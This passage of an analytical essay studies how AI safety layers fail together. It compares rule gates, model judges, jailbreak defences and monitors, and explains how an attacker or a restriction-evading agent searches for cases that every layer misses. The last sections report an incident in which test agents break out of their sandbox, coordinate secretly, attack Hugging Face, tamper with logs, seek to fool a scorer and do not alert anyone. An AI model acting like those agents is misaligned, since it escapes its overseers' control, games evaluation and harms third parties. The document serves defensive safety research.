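Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model itself behave safely. They compare seven techniques, such as training on human ratings, with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in capability, and a technique being so expensive, or reducing performance so much, that developers skip it. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes, although they also differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves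 out monitoring, so it doesn't directly measure the overlap between a boundary and an inspector. But it leads to much the same advice that Littlewood and Strigini give for security layers: a technique that fails under different conditions from the others is often more valuable than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

### An attacker who chooses the case

Each of these joint miss rates is an average over some collection of cases. Ghanem defines independence for a particular distribution of cases, so layers that are independent for one distribution may not be for another, and an adaptive attacker can choose the distribution.

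In the example with easy and hard cases, the two layers together miss 1.69% of random cases. An attacker who knows which cases are hard will use only those and get past both layers 41% × 41% ≈ 17% of the time. The difference can be even larger with fixed rules. If two rules together miss only one harmful case in a million, an attacker who knows that case will succeed every time. The average correlation between the layers doesn't matter against such an attacker, and could even be negative. The miss rate for random cases is the average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), but the success rate for an attacker with full knowledge is the maximum.

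The average is still the right figure for an agent's own mistakes, as long as the test cases resemble those mistakes, because an agent that misreads a request doesn't usually look for the one action that both layers permit. But an agent trying to get around a restriction might look for that action, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

One reply is that attackers rarely start with full knowledge. They have to find a case that both layers miss, and each failure may expose them. With a 10% chance of being shut out after each failure, the formula used earlier for a single detector gives these results for two layers:

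| Situation | Success per attempt | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers that each miss 5% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| The layers with easy and hard cases, attacked at random | 1.69% | 15% |
| The same layers, attacked only with hard cases | 17% | 67% |
| A known case that both layers always miss | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that correlation still matters against an attacker who has to search. Each layer's miss rate is the same in both rows, but the overlap in what the layers miss makes the attacker about six times as likely to succeed.

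The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on what they learn from each failure. Suppose one wording in 20 gets past the judge, one route in 20 gets past the proxy, and the attacker can change either without affecting the other. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, finding a combination that works takes 400 random attempts on average. If each refusal shows which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can solve the two problems separately, in about 40 attempts. A defender can make the search harder by returning the same message for every refusal and recording the reason in a private log. But an agent doing legitimate work often needs the reason a call failed so that it can try something else.

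The reply is weakest when the defender doesn't see the attacker's failures. As with a single detector, an attacker who has a copy of both layers can practice in private. An attacker can also spread the search over many companies with the same defenses, so that each company sees only a few failures. And an agent that can read a monitor's code may find a gap without making any attempts.

It therefore helps if at least one layer is hard to copy. An attacker can practice against a judge that runs on a publicly available model, but may not know which addresses a company's proxy permits or which account its uploads must use. This secrecy only slows the attacker down, because an agent inside the boundary can learn the rules by testing them. However, the proxy logs each request it refuses during those tests.

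## Measurements of how often layers fail together

In October 2026 Yang ran several gates, which check an agent's actions before they take effect, on the same harmful cases and counted how often they failed together. One gate was a set of pattern rules, and the others were language-model judges. The study tests whether two inspectors that work on different principles fail together less often than two that work on the same one. It doesn't test a sandbox or a proxy, because all the gates inspect the text of an action.

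### Rules and judges on 560 harmful actions

Yang took 1,119 labeled agent actions from three collections and measured misses on the 560 that a gate should block. The rule layer consisted of the 174 regular expressions described earlier. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer returned allow, warn, block or review, where "review" means a person decides. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because in 126 of the 560 harmful cases it contained a word that revealed the danger.

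If a miss means that a layer allowed a harmful action or only warned about it, the central contrast is this:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Product | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Multiplying the miss rates of the rules and Opus gives a good estimate of how often both miss the same harmful action, but the same calculation for the two judges, Opus and Haiku, gives an estimate that is far too low. Opus missed 59 harmful actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, or 49%, although it missed only 10.5% of all 560. The rules missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, slightly less than their overall rate. Haiku is therefore a much weaker check on Opus than its overall miss rate suggests, while the rules are about as good a check as their overall rate suggests.

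The other pairs followed the same pattern. Researchers usually measure such overlap with the correlation φ, which is the covariance of the misses on a standard scale:

φ = (joint miss rate − p₁ × p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between two layers' misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same cases. It is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus, and −0.02 for the rules and Opus. The correlation is statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge.

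Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections. Its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another. Ghanem suggests that a likely reason is that models from different companies are often trained on much of the same public data.

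### How many layers a stack is worth

A simple measure of the overlap is the joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate rates. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind for a model that writes code and another that checks it. Here the ratio is about 0.9 for the rules and Opus and 4.7 for the two judges. But it is hard to compare between stacks, because its highest possible value depends on the miss rates. The maximum is 10 for two layers that each miss 10% of cases and 100 for two that each miss 1%.

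Yang instead calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. If n independent layers each missed a share g of harmful cases, all of them together would miss gⁿ. Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the actual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product, and solves for n:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate).

The result is the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

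- **Rules and Opus.** The geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1.
- **Haiku and Opus.** The geometric mean is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

Adding the rules to Opus is therefore worth a full extra layer, while adding Haiku is worth about a third of one. The figure slightly above 2 has no special meaning, since the rules and Opus missed seven cases together, one fewer than the eight expected if their misses were independent.

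The lowest possible value isn't always 1. Two layers can't jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone, so n can't fall below

ln(lowest miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate).

This floor is 1 if both layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as the rates move apart. For example, Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. If this blocklist were combined with a judge that misses 10.5%, the pair would score about 1.9 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. A value near 2 is therefore good evidence of independence only if the floor is much lower. For the rules and Opus, the floor is 1.06.

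Over all the pairs, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.8 and 2.1.

### A more accurate layer can add nothing

In Yang's data, adding the rules to the three Claude judges would have stopped more harmful actions than adding GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 missed fewer on its own. If "review" counts as a miss, the three judges together let through 32 of the 560 harmful actions. The rules caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Used alone, GPT-5.5 had a miss rate of 9.8%, compared with 13.9% for the rules.

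Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the larger rule set caught no additional case that any group of three judges had let through. Nearly all the newly caught actions came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught those.

This was a single pack, and other rules might fill gaps. A company can check by testing a candidate layer on the cases its existing layers miss, which is a smaller test than measuring the candidate's accuracy on everything. The layer has to catch some of those cases, and independence from the other layers doesn't guarantee that. The crude blocklist caught only 2 of the 32 actions that got past the three judges.

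### Whether asking a person counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the harmful actions, far more than any other layer. If a person stops all 47, its miss rate is 1.4%, the best of the judges. If nobody stops them, its miss rate is 9.8%, which is ordinary for a judge. Yang calculated every result both ways, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether a review counted as a catch. Each time, counting it as a catch favored the judge that returned "review" most often.

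| Stack | Cases missed by every layer, if a review is a catch | Cases missed by every layer, if a review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| The three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

If a review counts as a catch, the four judges together let through fewer actions than the rules with Opus. If it counts as a miss, the rules with any single judge let through fewer than the four judges together.

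Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how often reviewers stop the harmful cases escalated to them. Testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, its miss rate would be 8.7%, close to the pessimistic figure. A company should measure how often its own reviewers stop harmful cases before it credits a judge for escalating them.

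### How far the result reaches

The rules' miss rate depends on which actions they face. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of Yang's collections, but developers had tuned them on one of these and repaired gaps that the other had exposed. On the outside collection, which covers areas such as cloud accounts and databases, the rules missed 52.9%. The pair still did well there, mainly because Opus, the judge, caught 45 of the 46 actions that the rules missed. If the coding agent uses tools that nobody has written rules for, its developers should expect the rules' miss rate to be closer to 53% than to 6%.

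The rules and Opus also had only seven joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the four pairs of the rules and a judge passed the statistical test Yang had planned for establishing independence. The data therefore show no dependence between rules and judges, but they can't rule out a moderate amount. The contrast with the pairs of judges is firmer. It appeared again when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, although the judges' own miss rates changed a great deal. One version of Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions and another only 21.

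Why the judges fail together remains unclear. They may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimated the difficulty of each action from the errors of other layers. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers went into the estimate and what counted as a miss. Yang also checked one possible shared weakness, disguised commands, and found that they got past two judges at once less often than plain commands did. If the judges share a weakness, a second judge with a different design could avoid it, but if the action doesn't reveal enough to be judged, the second layer needs more information.

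Rules and judges can also miss the same cases when those cases are hard. Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. The rules' misses overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' did with one another, but the overlap was still about halfway between independence and complete overlap. A company can't assume that two layers that fail independently on ordinary cases will also do so on hard ones.

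No attacker adapted to the defenses in any of these tests, so the joint miss rates don't apply to an attacker who looks for the cases that both layers miss.

Yang tested no fixed mechanism other than regular expressions, so applying the result to a sandbox is an extrapolation. Persuasive text has no effect on a sandbox, which is a reason to expect its failures to overlap little with a judge's. But both can let through a subtle weakness in the project's code, and for such cases the overlap could be larger than any Yang measured between rules and judges.

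### Seven defenses around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) measured how often layers fail together under attack in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. They tested seven layers meant to stop jailbreaks, ranging from simple text statistics to probes of the model's internal activity and a separate guard model. An adaptive attacker tried to get harmful answers past each layer.

Attacks on different layers tended to succeed with the same harmful requests. The correlation was positive in all 15 measurable pairs of layers, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. Joint miss rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than the product of the individual miss rates. Most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared requests of similar difficulty, so the layers' designs may have contributed little to it.

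In a revised version of the experiment, Alotaibi and colleagues added a control. They ran the same attack three times on a model with no added defenses and compared the requests on which it succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. The correlation between pairs of defenses, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so no pair clearly exceeded the control. Much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get through than others, and without the control it might have been attributed to the layers. Difficulty explained 71% of the correlation with the first model and 34% with a second model that refuses harmful requests more readily.

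The researchers also attacked several layers at once:

| Stack | Attacks that succeeded | Prediction from separate tests | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The six layers together did better than the best of them alone, but the gain was well short of what was expected. With the guard model included, the other six added almost no benefit that the test could detect, but they did add false alarms. The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, rather than the 60% expected from testing the layers separately, because some layers change the prompt and so affect how the model and the other layers respond.

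The prediction can also overestimate how often an attack will succeed. In the first version of the experiment, the separate results predicted success on 19% of requests, but the attack on the six layers together found no working prompt. Separate tests can help a company discard layers that do nothing, but the company can only measure how much protection the assembled stack provides by attacking it as a whole.

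The best layer, the guard model, let through 3% of attacks from the main search method but 19% from another, which had far fewer attempts. A company that chose its second layer by testing it against one kind of attack could easily overrate it. The study covers only attacks asking two small, older models for forbidden text, and none of its layers limits what an agent can reach. Its figures are therefore little help in estimating how often a guard model and a network proxy would fail together.

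### One mistake in programs by many coding agents

Developers could also try to get independent checks by having different AI systems write them. But Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and found that different setups can still produce the same mistake. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of these never failed in the million tests that followed. The other 21 formed 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

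Most of the programs that failed had made the same geometric mistake, which changing the programming language would not correct. In two places, the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that can contain them.

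A majority vote among three programs can't correct the shared mistake either if two of them make it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 tests, calculated from the totals. That is close to the 419 tests on which at least two programs failed within each language, so most of the failures left after voting came from the shared mistake.

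Much of the average benefit of voting also comes from outvoting one bad program. That program caused 10,469 of roughly 18,600 failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The remaining 47 programs failed 173 times on average, compared with 131 for the groups of three. Voting works well against one unusually bad program, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which one it is, but it helps much less when many programs make the same mistake.

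*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on a wider range of tasks. The study tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have brought. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

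These studies are about writing code, but they suggest that the same model with a new prompt is probably the weakest choice for a second judge, and that a different model is somewhat better. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguous specification. Two judges given the same vague policy may misread it in the same way, so clarifying the policy could help more than adding a third judge.

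### Similar errors in different models

Models also share errors when they only have to give a verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. In the main test, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

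effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

As more judges with the same correlation join, the number rises toward a limit of 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

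Kohli's effective votes differ from Yang's equivalent layers because they apply to a majority vote, while Yang's figure concerns cases that every layer misses. Many of the sentences are also ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, but this explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Difficulty explained much more in the jailbreak study, but that study measured it by how often attacks on the undefended model had succeeded, and items that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for models.

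Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. According to Kohli, the study compared more than 350 models, and on some tests two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, they would match by chance 33% of the time. A stronger second judge may still reduce how often both judges miss the same case, because it misses fewer cases, but the reduction could be smaller than its accuracy suggests.

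*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. A person who reviews a judge's decisions may therefore add more independence than another model would, as long as they read the case before seeing the judge's verdict.

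Two studies of prompt injection detectors are more relevant to agents. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) reports that several detectors' errors were concentrated on the same hard, well-hidden attacks, though no two detectors made exactly the same errors. These differences make a second detector worth testing.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares three small classifiers with a language-model judge. All four did worst on the same kind of indirect attack, but for different reasons. The judge missed 80.5% of these attacks, yet it gave an attack of this kind a higher score than a harmless text about 91% of the time. A lower threshold could therefore catch many of the attacks it missed, though it would also cause some false alarms. Two of the classifiers could hardly distinguish the attacks from harmless text, so no threshold would help them. If a second detector misses the same cases as the first, a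 company should check whether the second detector's threshold is too high before replacing it.

The judge and the classifiers also reacted differently to text meant to influence the verdict, which made the judge less suspicious and two of the classifiers more suspicious. The classifiers were reacting to the form of the text, not resisting the manipulation, and for the same reason they miss attacks in harmless-looking language. Still, an attacker would find it harder to write one text that gets past both the judge and the classifiers.

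### Different evidence for each layer

In all these comparisons, the models received the same material. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, gave different material to different models that approve or refuse payments. For example, some read the invoice, while others checked the company's own record of the supplier. False information in one source misled only the models that read it, regardless of which developer made them.

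The number of independent records therefore matters more than the number of judges. Zanolini compared two ways of combining the verdicts of twelve small models. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. Neither approach withstood every attack in the study, because attacks could also persuade models to refuse correct payments. Adding a fixed program that compares the fields of the records, and whose output persuasive text cannot change, made a safe and workable rule possible for all the attacks Zanolini measured.

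The coding agent's developers could apply this to uploads by having one judge read the agent's command and a second check take the destination and account from the proxy's log, which the agent can't edit. A misleading explanation in the command would then affect only the judge. This works less well for the agent's code changes, because there is usually no separate record of what a correct change looks like, and every reviewer has to read the same lines.

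## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. The incident tested both layers, since OpenAI relied on a boundary to keep the agents off the internet and on monitoring to detect problems.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The main outside account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers, from the evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact non-public information.

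### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To install software, they used one internal package service, which fetched packages from the internet for them. OpenAI gives these dates for what the agents did and what the company noticed:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another in the package service | Nothing |
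| Late May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw an agent using this message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it stopped working | Responders discovered the takeover and took the service offline |
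| July 6–7 | Tried to reach the internet through the rebuilt service and failed | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the evaluations |

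The first note came from an agent in a training run that lacked a file it needed. The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

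According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

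At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not learn of its own role until about a week after the breach, and judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

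### Four failures

The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they all relied on the same package service. That service had internet access and wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating with one another. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, which offered a way around both the virtual machine and the network controls.

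The second failure was that much of OpenAI's inspection wasn't running. The company had switched off its production classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. That is a good reason to switch off a safeguard that blocks actions, but not to go without a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff, which wouldn't change the test scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already ran reasoning monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

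Early warnings also failed to reach people who could act on them, or failed to persuade them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several, including an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On July 5, the leaders responsible for the security response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

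OpenAI restored the service before it understood how the agents had misused it. Responders removed the shared credentials, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator control, and restricted the requests agents could make. These were sensible repairs to the problems they had found, but the evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

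Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but did not change the models. The research model that drove the attack had trained while the first message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI later found that one of its training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents probed more as the run went on. If responders had understood this, they would have had reason to distrust the model as well as the service.

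### Whether the failures shared a cause

Two failures can share a cause, or one can lead to the other. The first possibility matters more for anyone who multiplies miss rates, because a common cause can defeat both layers at once. The four failures form six pairs:

| Pair of failures | Likely link |
|---|---|
| Shared service and missing monitors | Common cause: trust in the sandbox |
| Shared service and unheeded warnings | Possibly the same trust, if staff expected the sandbox to contain the agents |
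| Shared service and early restart | Common cause: many workloads needed the service |
| Missing monitors and unheeded warnings | One worsened the other: responders had network alerts but no reports on the agents' plans |
| Missing monitors and early restart | One worsened the other: monitors could have revealed what the agents wanted from the service |
| Unheeded warnings and early restart | One led to the other: leaders resumed testing without knowing what colleagues had seen |

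The belief that a sandboxed test needs fewer safeguards is the most important of these links because it connects the boundary with inspection. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it secure. If that is why nobody required reasoning monitors there, inspection was missing where a boundary failure would do the most harm. No monitor was running on these agents, so monitoring could not catch anything the boundary missed.

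The evidence for this belief is indirect. OpenAI attributes the missing classifiers to the purpose of the test and says that its reasoning monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research, so the gap may have been an oversight. The company does not explain why staff let the evaluation continue in June or why it resumed testing so soon in July. Many workloads installed their software through the service, so a long shutdown would have been disruptive, but this is an inference.

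The agents also came close to creating a common cause of failure for the boundary and the monitoring. On July 19 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But the credentials were in a store that the agents could reach after breaking out, so a failure of the boundary also put the monitoring at risk.

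### Whether current monitors would have caught it

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If this is right, inspection could have made up for the failed boundary.

The agents' openness in their reasoning makes the claim plausible. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Many also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They tried hard to tamper with the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it.

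The monitor would also have had many chances. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, about two days before the breach, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each of them, independently, the chance that it would miss all 53 would be

0.9^53 ≈ 0.4%.

However, OpenAI made this claim with hindsight. After the incident, it improved its monitor's recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) for the kinds of behavior that had occurred, in order to review old transcripts. OpenAI doesn't say whether the deployed monitor in its claim includes these improvements.

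How much this matters depends on what the monitor would have done without the improvements. If it would have detected the behavior even occasionally, they hardly affect the claim, since one detection among dozens of agents was enough. But the misses may not have been independent, because the agents ran mostly on the same model and did similar things. A monitor that classified notes in a package service as harmless could have missed all 53, and hindsight would remove this kind of error. The agents' explicit talk of cheating and getting around restrictions makes a complete miss less likely, but not impossible.

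Hindsight weakens the claim much more when it is read as a prediction about future incidents. A monitor that recognizes message boards and attacks on a package service may still miss other kinds of misbehavior. A better test would run the pre-July monitor on the old transcripts and the current monitor on misbehavior its developers had never seen.

Results from such a test should also include the false alarm rate, which neither of OpenAI's two reports on the incident gives. ExploitGym tasks require agents to plan attacks, so a monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from one on OpenAI's own systems. The July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had behaved well and the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.1% of that group, staff would have received 20 false alarms along with the real ones.

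OpenAI's claim also covers only when the monitor would have paged the team. It doesn't show that the team would have stopped the attack, and the staff who investigated the June 27 alert let the evaluation continue.

No outsider has settled the question. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their study would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, although they think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Their study also shows how hard it is to inspect such an incident afterward. They found that agents falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze most of the material. It often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying and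 sometimes excused their behavior.

### The effect of the production setup

After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could be less than a hundredth as high with the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products as with the simpler prompts the company uses to test research models.

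This drop of more than 100-fold suggests that the evaluations ran under conditions that made misbehavior far more likely than in ordinary use. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this much, so the typical reduction may be smaller. The improvement also comes from influencing what the model tries to do, not from an enforcement boundary or content inspection. Instructions had already failed in July, when the agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw but they spent days looking for ways around this rule.

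A low attack rate may not be enough when many agents can share what they find. If 10% of agents attacked the infrastructure under the simpler prompts and 0.1% under the production setup, 20,000 agents in the production setup would still include 20 attackers. In July, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

OpenAI also ran its auto-review model, which checks actions that need extra permissions before they take effect, on transcripts from the incident. The preliminary tests found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Unlike a reasoning monitor that pages staff, auto-review can block an action itself, so this result is more relevant to prevention. But the agents might have responded to a refusal by looking for another route, which tests on recorded transcripts can't show.

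### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reforms address all four failures. The company removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Two separate sets of network controls restrict these machines, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web material. These changes should make it much harder for a flaw in one service to compromise the whole boundary, provided the two sets of controls don't share credentials or software.

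Reasoning monitoring is now mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the more capable Astra class, it is also mandatory in all other research use with tools. This closes the gap in coverage, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the monitors may catch less on the newer models than they would have caught in July.

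For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

The 30-minute rule could have made a large difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluations until 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of a machine outside their containers. Even if paging someone had taken half an hour, the rule would have required a pause shortly after 13:00, before either event.

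The rule might also have changed the outcome in June. Staff had found that the alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe. A rule that halts work by default also makes false alarms disruptive. If they are frequent, researchers will have a reason to press for lower severity ratings, and an alert like the one in June could again fall below the threshold. OpenAI is therefore writing clearer rules on when to escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

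### Whether better security will be enough

Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that companies can strengthen their sandboxes, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and those with the same motives will keep looking for gaps. Cotra therefore wants research and enforced minimum standards aimed at producing models that aren't motivated to cheat.

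The incident is weak evidence that good security would fail, because OpenAI's security had known problems. An internal team had seen the misuse about six weeks before the breach, and the reasoning monitors weren't running. Acting on the June alert might have been enough to prevent the attack. But the incident is stronger evidence for Cotra's argument, which is about future agents. Despite the repairs, agents had found new ways to communicate, take over a virtual machine and reach the internet within two days of the restart.

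OpenAI accepts part of the argument. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It also paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards.

The agents' behavior suggests how much such training would have to change. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack sped up, more than 90% soon joined it. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a person to what the others were doing, and none tried.
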